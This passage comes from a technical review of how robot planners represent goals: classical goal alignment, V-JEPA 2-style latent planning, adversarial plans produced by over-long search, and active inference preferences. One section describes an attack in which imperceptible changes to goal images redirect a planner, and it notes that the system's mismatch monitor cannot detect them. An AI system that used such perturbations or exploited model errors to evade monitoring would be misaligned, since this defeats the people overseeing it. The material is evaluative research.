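To decide what to ask, the robot in *Goal Alignment* uses a plan that the user supplies, $\pi_H$. In the tea example, this plan has the robot climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The real robot can't climb, but the plan is still informative. If it would give the user everything they want in the world as they imagine it, then the real goal must be somewhere among the facts that would be true at the end. With $D_H$ and $I_H$ as the user's beliefs about the robot's actions and the starting state:

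$$G_H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S_H, \qquad S_H = T(\pi_H, I_H, D_H)$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. If the robot can't achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists.
2. It works out $S_H$, the end state that the user expects. If it can make every fact in $S_H$ true by some route of its own, it does so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, it ranks the facts in $S_H$ that the user didn't state and asks whether the most informative one matters.
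4. If the answer is yes, the robot adds the fact to the goal. If it can't achieve the enlarged goal, it reports that no plan exists.
5. If the answer is no, the robot drops the fact. If it can now achieve all the facts that remain, including those it hasn't asked about, it carries out that plan. Otherwise, it asks about the next fact.

The robot with the tea can't make "used the ladder" true. Once the user says the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can fetch the good leaves another way. The procedure took an average of 4.2 questions in this example.

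The ranking depends partly on how likely each fact $f$ is to belong to the real goal:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_H) - C(\hat{\pi}^*_f)|}$$

$C$ is the number of actions in a plan, and $\hat{\pi}^*_f$ is the shortest plan that the user believes would achieve both the stated goal and $f$. $\beta$ reflects how reliably the user picks short plans. Suppose the user's plan has eight steps, the shortest plan for tea with good leaves also has eight, and the shortest plan for tea in a blue mug has five. With $\beta = 1$, good leaves get a weight of 1 and the blue mug about 0.05, because wanting good leaves would explain the three extra steps.

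Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions, five from each of five domains: stacking blocks, driving trucks, running lifts, exploring with rovers and delivering packages. They removed one random fact from each goal to create the stated goal, and removed random preconditions and delete effects from the robot's model to create the user's beliefs. A program answered the questions in place of human users.

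The robot needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems. In the other 12, it asked an average of roughly three quarters of the possible questions. In the block problems, which had at most eight facts to ask about, it asked about nearly all of them. The hardest rover problem took an average of 29 questions out of a possible 55. The method therefore saves many questions when the robot can reproduce the whole expected result, but far fewer when it can't.

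The version for reward functions in *Expectation Alignment* uses the user's reward to identify possible goals and forbidden states. In the world as the user imagines it, states that every optimal policy would visit might be goals, and states that none would visit might be forbidden. The method then asks the user about any of these states that cause conflicts. In five kinds of grid world, it needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the domain and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers one intended reward function from the stated one, violated the user's expectations in almost every setting.

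### What the robot must know about the user

Both methods assume that the robot already knows what the user believes about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan point to other research on learning these beliefs, but learning them is a large part of the problem, since users rarely describe what they take for granted.

Suppose the cup robot's user thinks the shelf is empty and the glass is on the table. The user plans to lift the cup and shelve it, and so expects to end up with the cup on the shelf and an intact glass on the table. The robot can produce exactly this end state with the four-step plan. If its facts include "glass not broken", it rejects the three-step plan without asking a question, and nobody has to write a rule about glasses.

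Now suppose the user wrongly believes that the glass is already broken and the shelf is empty. The expected end state then includes a broken glass. In the second step of the procedure, the robot tries to reproduce that whole state, which it can do by sweeping the glass off the shelf. It would break an intact glass to match the user's mistake, again without asking. Although the user would surely disagree, this counts as a success under the formal definition, because the definition requires that the real goal include only what the user expects to be true at the end.

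The method also assumes that the user's plan would work if the user's beliefs were true. Mechergui and Sreedharan name faulty reasoning as one cause of bad goals, but a user who reasons badly could also supply a faulty plan. The real goal might then include facts outside $S_H$, which the robot would never ask about. The user and the robot must also share a vocabulary, and the user must answer every question correctly, which is a lot to expect when there are 29 questions.

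Every simulated user in the tests overestimated the robot, because deleting preconditions and delete effects makes the imagined robot more capable than the real one. Underestimating the robot may matter more for safety. A user who doesn't know that the robot can sweep things off shelves has no reason to forbid it, and a more capable agent will have more plans that its user doesn't know to forbid.

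## Robots that plan toward a picture of the goal

A classical planner can only pursue goals that its list of facts can express, and a person has to write that list. A robot that plans toward a photograph doesn't need such a list, because it learns from video how to summarize a scene in numbers. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe V-JEPA 2-AC, a system of this kind that they built at Meta and tested on real robot arms. It uses no reward in training or planning, though it does give every plan a single score.

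### Learning to predict from video

In the first of two training stages, Assran and colleagues trained an encoder on more than a million hours of unlabeled internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had a second network predict the encoder's summary of the hidden parts. Predicting summaries instead of pixels lets the networks ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had proposed this approach, called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022 as part of a wider design for autonomous machines.

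In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The predictor estimates the next summary from the current summary, the gripper's state and an action. The gripper's state in each frame is seven numbers: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers over a quarter of a second. The recordings include failed attempts, and the training used no labels for the task or for success, so the predictor learns what movements do but not which ones are good.

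### Choosing an action

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the finished result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimize this planning cost:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \| P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the summary of the current camera image, $s_k$ is the state of the gripper, $z_g$ is the summary of the photograph, and $P$ is the predicted summary after $T$ actions. The small 1 stands for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries. For example, the distance between (2, 5, 1) and (3, 5, −1) is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. V-JEPA 2-AC's summaries have 360,448 entries, 1,408 for each square of a 16-by-16 grid over the image.

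The planner searches with the cross-entropy method. In each round, it draws 800 candidate actions, taking each of an action's seven numbers from a separate bell curve that starts centred on zero. It then adjusts the centre and width of each curve to match the ten best-scoring candidates. After ten rounds, it chooses the action at the centre of the final curves.

Suppose the cup robot needs to move its gripper five centimetres to the left. The first candidates go in all directions, and the ten with the best scores might go between two and nine centimetres left. The next round concentrates on that range, and by the last round nearly all the candidates are close to the one that scores best under the model. The method needs only predictions from a world model, so it works with almost any of them. It also converges on whatever scores well under the model, even if the model's predictions are wrong.

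The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and plans again. In these experiments $T$ was 1, so the planner looked only one movement ahead, and that movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres. Each decision took 16 seconds on one graphics card.

Replanning makes up for many errors. For example, the predictor infers from the image which direction is left, and is off by an angle that depends on the camera's position. The arm still came within four centimetres of its target in all three reaching tests, though by a less direct route. Even so, Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions before settling on one that worked well.

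### Results on real robots

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that don't appear in the Droid recordings, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a network that learns to imitate recorded demonstrations and also accepts a goal image. In the second laboratory, they also ran the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a model that generates video, in place of their own predictor.

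| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
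| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did at least as well as the alternatives on every task. Cosmos was also much slower, taking four minutes to choose an action even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. But there were few trials, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Comparisons between tasks are also unreliable. For example, the robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, although the longer task includes a grasp.

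For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the robot three pictures: the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The robot planned toward each picture in turn, for four steps, then ten, then four. A person had therefore already worked out the stages of the task.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same kind of planner with only the final picture, and it failed in all 100 pick-and-place trials. To move a cup from left to right, the arm must first go left to fetch it, which can make the camera image look less like the goal picture. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead tends to reject that movement. The paper adds a second world model that predicts in larger steps, and the ordinary planner uses that model's first predicted state as a sub-goal. This raised the success rate to 70% with a cup and 60% with a box.

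In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that even with a perfect world model, a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead and scores plans by latent distance gets stuck wherever no state within $H$ steps is closer to the goal. They also point out that a planner may generate sub-goals it can't reach. When a cup blocked a drawer, the two-level system pulled at the drawer anyway. They instead trained the upper level to predict where the lower level would actually end up, and their robot moved the cup first.

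The pictures that people supplied also limited how the robot could reach its goal, because they fixed the stages it had to pass through. A planner that generates its own sub-goals is more useful, but nobody has approved the intermediate states it aims for.

### Related systems

Several smaller systems plan in the same way, mostly in simulation. PLDM, the planner in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, learns its encoder and predictor together from recordings. The system in *DINO-WM* keeps an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and learns only to predict how the encoder's summaries of images change. A later system, JEPA-WM, uses the same encoder with a different predictor. LeWorldModel learns both parts together and reduces each image to 192 numbers. *Fast LeWorldModel* reports average success rates of 79.5% for PLDM, 84.8% for DINO-WM and 85.8% for LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. DINO-WM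 was the best of the three at moving a cube, and LeWorldModel was the best at Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle.

When an encoder and a predictor learn together, they can make every prediction perfect by giving every image the same summary. LeWorldModel's training includes a penalty that prevents this by keeping the summaries spread out. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the penalty reduced the model's prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but also lowered its success rate on every task. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model is good for planning.

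### When more search makes a plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that searching longer for a plan often produces a worse one. They gave DINO-WM 148 problems from the Wall task, in which a simulated agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner drew 300 candidate plans per round for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran its current plan in the simulator from the original starting point, without replanning.

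The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so the plans were still improving by the planner's own measure. After 30 rounds, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems that at least one of its plans had solved.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when carried out. The name comes from adversarial examples, images optimized until a classifier confidently mistakes them for something else. A planner can do much the same to a world model, since a plan's predicted cost may be low either because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose ten good plans among many thousands have a predicted cost of 1, and one bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 because of a rare error. A short search will probably miss the bad plan,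 but a long one is likely to find and choose it. On Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

The Wall result came from an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The search therefore chose actions that were too large. The model's ordinary validation error had looked normal. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%.

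Wall was a severe case, but Tian and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's own scores can't reliably identify failing plans. In a random pair of one failing and one working plan, the failing plan gets the worse score about 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on a task with a cube; chance would be 50%. Measuring how unusual the predicted states are identifies the failing plan at most 63% of the time. This is expected, because the search selected every plan for a predicted ending that looks like the goal.

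Limiting actions to the range in the training data also failed as a general remedy. It raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. Even actions within that range can form a sequence that the model gets wrong.

### The round-trip check

The search optimizes how the predicted ending looks, but not whether the planned actions fit the predicted states. Tian and colleagues use this gap to steer the planner away from adversarial plans. They train a small network to look at two consecutive states and estimate the movement that would lead from one to the other. The planner then adds a penalty when that estimate differs from the planned movement:

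$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost, $r$ is the average squared mismatch and $\lambda$ is a weight. For example, an adversarial plan might call for 10 units of movement between two predicted states that look only 5 units apart. The squared mismatch is then 25, while a good plan's would be close to zero.

The check doesn't need to recognize adversarial plans in general. The planner only ranks candidates against each other, so the extra penalty on the adversarial plan just has to outweigh the model's mistaken preference for it:

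$$\lambda\,[\,r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}})\,] > \hat{c}(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat{c}(a^{\text{adv}})$$

Here, $a^{\text{adv}}$ is the best adversarial plan and $a^{\text{gen}}$ is the best genuine one. If their predicted costs are 0.5 and 1, as in the earlier example, the adversarial plan's penalty has to exceed the genuine plan's by more than 0.5.

These world models predict one state for every five actions, so the check compares only the sum of the five. Five moves of one unit lead to the same place as one move of five units and four pauses. No network could determine which sequence was taken from only the states before and after it, so a check on individual actions would penalize good plans.

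The check raised success on Wall after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It raised success in all seven combinations that had lost many problems, significantly in five, and added at most about 3% to planning time in the main tests.

The check didn't help where the search already worked well. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, success fell from 67% to 52%. The check raised success only from 37% to 41% on a task in which the planner controls an arm through its joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up. Replanning can also make the check unnecessary. The standard Wall settings stop each search after ten rounds and let the agent plan again. With two plans, the success rate was 88% without the check and 89% with it.

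A longer search can also weaken the check. With 60 rounds, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65%, though it hardly changed on two other tasks. The planner may be exploiting errors in the checking network as well. The check also can't help if the predicted state is correct but resembles the photograph for the wrong reasons.

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, tackle this by adding a second description of the goal, a list of numbers specifying the desired state. Plans have to match both the picture and the numbers. On four tasks with LeWorldModel, average success rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. Some of this gain may have come from other changes, such as starting the search from actions suggested by a network that learned from expert demonstrations. The user also has to supply the numbers, which is less convenient than supplying only a photograph.

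### Does the distance pick the right plan?

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, carried out every candidate plan from the planner's last round to see which worked. In a simulated maze, JEPA-WM succeeded in 91% of episodes when it could replan. When it planned only once, the best-scoring candidate after a full search succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a random candidate from the same round succeeded in 76.9%, so choosing by score in that round gave no advantage.

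The score still had some value. Earlier rounds had used it to discard thousands of candidates, so even a random survivor was usually good. After a much smaller search, the best-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%. But in 90.3% of those episodes, at least one candidate would have worked, so choosing by score often missed a successful plan that the search had found. An overall success rate can hide such mistakes because the agent gets several chances to correct them, but a robot that has dropped a cup may not get another chance.

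Bad rankings can come from wrong predictions or from a poor measure of distance. To separate the two, Zhang and Li scored each candidate again, using the real final image instead of the predicted one. They rated the choices on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random. In the maze, the rating fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with perfect predictions, the planner would often have picked the wrong plan.

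The evidence on Push-T is mixed. Min and colleagues, who used a different set of candidates and compared whole rankings, found that using real outcomes improved the choice considerably for all five kinds of world model they tested. On a cube task, however, real outcomes didn't help any of the five, and closeness to the goal picture was a very poor guide to whether the cube was near the right place.

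*Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar problem with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder. Planning with it succeeded in 20% of tasks that involved rotating an object and in none that involved placing one, and prediction errors couldn't fully explain the failures. A system with summaries organized around separate objects succeeded in 83.3% of the rotation tasks and 76.7% of the placement tasks.

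### Altered goal images

An attacker can also exploit the encoder. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) altered the goal pictures given to LeWorldModel on Push-T. They changed each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice, and chose the changes so that the encoder's summary of the picture would resemble that of a scene with the block in a different place. Success fell from 87% to 32%, although random changes twice as large did no harm.

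The altered pictures redirected the planner toward a goal the attacker chose. With changes of up to 8 levels, the block ended up closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

LeWorldModel comes with a monitor that compares each predicted observation with the real one and flags mismatches. The monitor can't detect an altered goal picture, because the model never predicts the goal. The round-trip check would probably miss it too, since the planned actions still fit the predicted states. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the goal picture with the first camera image, but they didn't test any defence. Their attack requires the encoder's weights, which are public in this case, and an image of the false scene. They tried it only in simulation.

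A person who approves a goal photograph may therefore not be approving the goal that the planner pursues. That goal is a list of 192 numbers, which nobody can check by eye, whereas a classical goal such as "cup on shelf" is readable to anyone who knows the notation.

### How adversarial plans differ from reward hacking

Adversarial plans have a lot in common with reward hacking, because in both cases further search drives a proxy and the real objective apart.

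The agent that flipped the Lego block did raise the block's bottom face, which is what its reward measured. An adversarial plan doesn't achieve even what its proxy measures. If the robot carries out the plan, photographs the result and computes the distance to the goal image again, the distance will be large.

| Predicted distance to the goal picture | Actual distance | Is the user satisfied? | What went wrong |
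|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | No | The model mispredicted what the actions would do |
| Small | Small | No | The distance is a poor measure of what the user wants |
| Small | Small | Yes | Nothing |

An adversarial plan is easier to discover than a plan that reaches a state that only looks right, because the failure is visible in the camera image and nobody has to judge what the user wanted. The robot can then replan, and engineers can correct the training data or collect more. If the cup robot matches the photograph by holding the cup close to the lens, the new camera image matches the goal, so the robot has no reason to replan. More accurate world models should make adversarial plans rarer, but they would also make planners better at reaching states that only look right.

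An adversarial plan usually makes a robot fail at its task, though the robot can still break things. With a flawed measure, the robot can instead succeed at something its user never wanted, and a more capable robot would do so more reliably.

### What a picture cannot express

A photograph of a cup on a shelf also shows the lighting, the other objects and the position of the robot's arm. The user may care only about the cup, but the planner scores plans against the whole image. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The user wants the robot to reach a place, but the goal picture also shows the pose of every leg. The system learns several levels of summary, and the higher levels keep the robot's position but lose detail about its legs. With three levels, success rose from 18% to 73%, partly because the system also divides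 the route into shorter stages.

In this system, the higher levels keep whatever remains predictable over longer periods, which may not be what the user cares about. Encoders also give some parts of a scene more weight than others without anyone choosing those weights. Bhosikar and colleagues found that on Push-T, moving the block by one pixel changed LeWorldModel's summary about three times as much as moving the agent by one pixel. A designer who writes a reward function has to choose such weights, and other people can read and question them.

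A single picture can't express alternatives either, such as the many acceptable scenes described by "Put the cup anywhere on the shelf." When the instruction is in words, He and colleagues generate several possible end states and score each plan against the nearest one, but with a goal photograph their planner has only one end state.

Some goals don't show up in a picture. A photograph can't show whether the tea is hot, the door is locked or the robot washed the cup before shelving it. A series of pictures can put stages in order, but it can't rule out events between them, as an "always" goal in classical planning can. Pictures also can't express conditional goals, such as leaving the cup on the table if the shelf is full.

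The user also needs a picture of something that hasn't happened yet, which may mean putting the cup on the shelf to photograph it. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that language may be a more natural way to state goals outside the laboratory.

Finally, a photograph doesn't indicate how much each departure from it would matter. If another object occupies the cup's place on the shelf, the planner will aim for the reachable scene with the smallest latent distance to the photograph, regardless of whether the user would prefer the cup a little to the left, on a different shelf or back on the table.

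## Active inference: goals as expected observations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain, represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations. This distribution, called the agent's prior preference, can cover many scenes and give each a weight, whereas a goal photograph shows only one acceptable scene. For example, it might give a probability of 0.7 to seeing the cup on the intended shelf, 0.25 to the shelf below and 0.05 to the table. The agent chooses plans that it predicts will make its observations match the distribution.

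### From prediction to action

Active inference builds on a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to report and passes on only the errors, as the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit explains in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but whose hand is empty, can remove the error either by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference describes both with the same equations. Kulveit considers the account of perception fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but says the extension to action is more disputed.

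This doesn't yet explain why anyone would want tea. Kulveit says that, by default, such a system would try to make its surroundings more predictable. The theory therefore adds predictions that evidence can't change, known as fixed priors. If evolution has fixed a prediction about body temperature, a cold person can't lower that prediction and has to warm up instead. Other goals can come from experience. A person who has learned that they wear a sweater in cold weather will predict wearing one, and so will pick it up on the way out.

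An artificial agent that uses active inference has a world model that predicts how actions change the state of the world and what the agent will observe in each state. When an observation arrives, the agent updates its beliefs about the state by minimizing variational free energy. This is an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observation. Planning concerns future observations, so it uses a related quantity, the expected free energy.

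### Expected free energy

For a single future moment, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write the expected free energy of a plan as the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid C)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

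- $\pi$ is a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions.
- $o$ is an observation and $s$ is a state of the world, which the agent may not see directly.
- $Q(s \mid \pi)$ and $Q(o \mid \pi)$ are the agent's predictions of the state and the observation if it follows the plan.
- $P(o \mid C)$ is the prior preference. The $C$ marks these probabilities as a goal, to distinguish them from the agent's predictions.
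- $P(o \mid s)$ is the probability of each observation in a given state.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals $\sum_o Q(o \mid \pi) \ln \frac{Q(o \mid \pi)}{P(o \mid C)}$, and it is zero only if the two match.
- $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, equal to $-\sum_o P(o \mid s) \ln P(o \mid s)$. It is zero if the state settles what the agent will observe.
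- $\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}$ is the average over the states that the agent predicts.

The agent adds up $G$ over each time step of the plan and favours plans with a low total, $G(\pi)$. In a common version, it chooses each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$. Expected free energy is therefore a cost function for planning that gives every plan a single score.

### Why the agent may prefer a less certain plan

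Suppose the cup robot's prior preference is 0.9 for seeing the cup on the shelf and 0.1 for seeing it on the table. The camera is perfectly reliable, so ambiguity is zero. A quick plan puts the cup on the shelf 80% of the time and leaves it on the table otherwise. A careful plan always shelves it. The risks are:

$$\text{quick: } 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044 \qquad \text{careful: } 1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105$$

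The agent prefers the quick plan, although it fails one time in five, because 80% is closer to 90% than 100% is by this measure. An agent that maximized the expected logarithm of the preference would choose the careful plan:

| Plan | Cup on shelf | Cup on table | Risk (lower is better) | Expected log-preference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.044 | −0.545 |
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 0.105 | −0.105 |
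| Leave the cup alone | 0 | 1 | 2.303 | −2.303 |

The two measures differ by the entropy of the predicted observations. For the quick plan the entropy is 0.500, and subtracting it from 0.545 gives the risk of 0.044, allowing for rounding. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) proves that matching a distribution always includes this entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the future varied. It also shows that the bonus makes agents curious, because they learn more about hidden states from observations that are varied and informative. In the cup example, the robot gets credit for finding out where the cup ended up, even though its own carelessness created the uncertainty.

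Millidge and colleagues suggest that matching could explain a puzzle in psychology. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more. The researchers suggest that this habit may help in changing environments by keeping people learning.

If the prior preference is very sharply peaked, matching it and maximizing its expected logarithm are equivalent. In the cup example, the agent switches from the quick plan to the careful one when the preference for the shelf passes about 0.924. A user who enters 0.9 to mean "I strongly prefer the shelf" will get the quick plan, while one who enters 0.95 will get the careful one, which most people wouldn't expect from such a small change.

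Ambiguity also matters when the camera is less reliable. Suppose another plan always puts the cup on the shelf, but in light so poor that the camera reports it on the table one time in ten. The predicted observations match the preference exactly, so the risk is zero, but the ambiguity is 0.325, which ranks this plan behind both the quick and the careful one. The ambiguity term discourages the agent from meeting its goal by relying on a noisy sensor.

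### Where preferences come from

Designers often set the preferences by hand. Sajid and colleagues tested an agent on a nine-square frozen lake with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. They set its preferences so that it expected to find the Frisbee $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as often as the hole. When the Frisbee and the hole swapped places several times, the agent scored 98.9 out of 100 on average, against 64 to 66 for three reinforcement learning agents. But its model already included both possible layouts, so it only had to work out which one applied. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent with further design choices might do as well.

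Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences from experience, so that they came to prefer whatever happened to them often. Some agents fell into the hole early, couldn't get out for the rest of the episode, and came to prefer holes. In one version, the agent went straight to the hole after five trials. Sajid and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because they consider an active inference agent successful if it behaves consistently over time. It would be an especially awkward failure for a user who wanted the Frisbee, because the agent competently pursues a goal that nobody chose.

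Preferences can also be learned from experts. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (Shin, Kim and Hwang, 2021), a network learned from 5,000 pairs of successive observations what an expert would be likely to see next. This helps when the agent has to move away from its goal before reaching it. In the Mountain Car task, for example, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A preference centred on the final position worked poorly, while the learned one worked well. Copying the expert's actions did about as well on Mountain Car and better on a pole-balancing task, so the evidence for learning preferences this way is modest.

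Other researchers copy the preferences from an existing reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) treated reward as another observation and gave the agent a preference over the rewards it would see. Their agent searched for plans with the cross-entropy method, as the picture-guided robots do. It mastered Mountain Car in a single trial, while a version that ignored information gain usually failed to explore far enough. Seeking information gave the agent no advantage on a task where random movements were enough to find the reward. Shin and colleagues also found that the information gain term made little difference, perhaps because their expert recordings already showed the agent where to go.

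### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compares four kinds of preferences. Few researchers had previously examined how the choice of preferences affects an agent. The agents in the study started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. Each considered 256 plans of four moves, only six of which reached the goal.

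A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spread it out, giving more to squares closer to the goal. Some agents had the same preference at every step, and others had shaped preferences, which set a different target for each step along a route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onward |
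| Soft, shaped | Agents learned more slowly and sometimes failed even late in training |
| Soft, unshaped | Success dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes |
| Hard, unshaped | The drop was smaller, but agents reached the goal slightly less often overall |

Shaping the preferences made the agents more successful, but they learned less about the grid. The agents without shaped preferences discovered all six routes, so they might cope better if one were blocked. A person who shapes a preference has already worked out the route, much like the people who gave V-JEPA 2-AC pictures of each stage of a task.

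The unshaped agents also sometimes rated failing plans above working ones, because they couldn't predict where the failing plans led. Suppose the preference is 0.9 for the goal square and 0.0125 for each of the other eight. A familiar plan that reaches the goal on its fourth move spends three moves on other squares, each with a risk of $\ln(1/0.0125) \approx 4.38$. Its total risk is about 13.2. For an unfamiliar plan that could lead anywhere, the agent might give every square a probability of one ninth at every step. The risk is about 1.71 per move, or 6.8 in total, so the unfamiliar plan looks better.

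Here the world model predicts almost nothing, and the divergence treats that vagueness as a partial match, whereas in an adversarial plan the model confidently predicts success. Favoring vague predictions may be useful in a harmless grid, since it encourages the agent to try new things, but a robot surrounded by glassware would have more reason to avoid plans whose results it couldn't predict. Torresan and colleagues found that soft preferences reduced the problem. The agents also usually recovered because they chose each action by summing the probabilities of all the plans that specified it, instead of following the single most probable plan.

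### Is a prior preference a reward by another name?

Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the problem of designing a reward function. For example, they ask whether a thermostat agent should be rewarded for turning on the heating only in winter. Giving the agent a preference for a comfortable temperature avoids this question, but rewarding it for reaching that temperature would too.

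A second argument concerns whether the goal belongs to the agent or the environment. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that in reinforcement learning the reward is part of the environment, so each environment has to provide its own. An active inference agent has its own preferences and would pursue them in any environment. Engineers therefore set up the two systems differently, but a designer still has to choose the preferences.

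Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Hard preferences correspond to rewards given only at the goal, soft preferences to rewards given along the way, and shaped preferences to the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning. The mathematics largely supports this conclusion. Shin and colleagues show that negative expected free energy has the same role as the value function in reinforcement learning, with the reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the preference plus an information term. When Sajid and colleagues converted the same rewards into preferences on the unchanging lake, their agent scored 99.5 and a reinforcement learning agent with a similar model scored 99.8.

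*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) derives the preference from a utility function, which is how economists describe what someone wants. The derivation assumes an agent that values utility but pays a cost for moving away from a default distribution $P$:

$$P^*(s \mid a) \propto P(s \mid a)\, e^{\beta U(s)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $U(s)$ is the utility of state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference favours high-utility states. Suppose the shelf has a utility of 1, the table has 0 and both are equally likely by default. A $\beta$ of 2.2 then gives the shelf 0.9 and the table 0.1, as in the cup example, and the robot chooses the quick plan. A $\beta$ of 4.6 gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and the robot chooses the careful plan. The designer therefore has to choose $\beta$ as well as the utilities, because the wrong $\beta$ can change the robot's behaviour even if the utilities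 are right.

Torresan and colleagues also cite a 2023 proof by Da Costa and colleagues that minimizing expected free energy maximizes reward over a limited number of steps, provided the planning is recursive and the preferences are built from the reward. The cup example shows that this result can't hold for every degree of softness in the preferences. No pair of fixed rewards for "shelf" and "table" would make a reward maximizer prefer the quick plan to both of the certain ones, because the quick plan's expected reward is an average of the two and can't exceed the larger. With soft preferences, active inference can therefore behave in ways that no fixed reward for each observation would produce.

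According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), earlier work found that active inference has a similarly close relationship with control as inference, a branch of reinforcement learning that also treats choosing actions as a problem of probability. The main difference is that active inference puts the reward into a distribution over outcomes, while control as inference adds a separate variable for whether an action is optimal.

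### Matching the observation without achieving the goal

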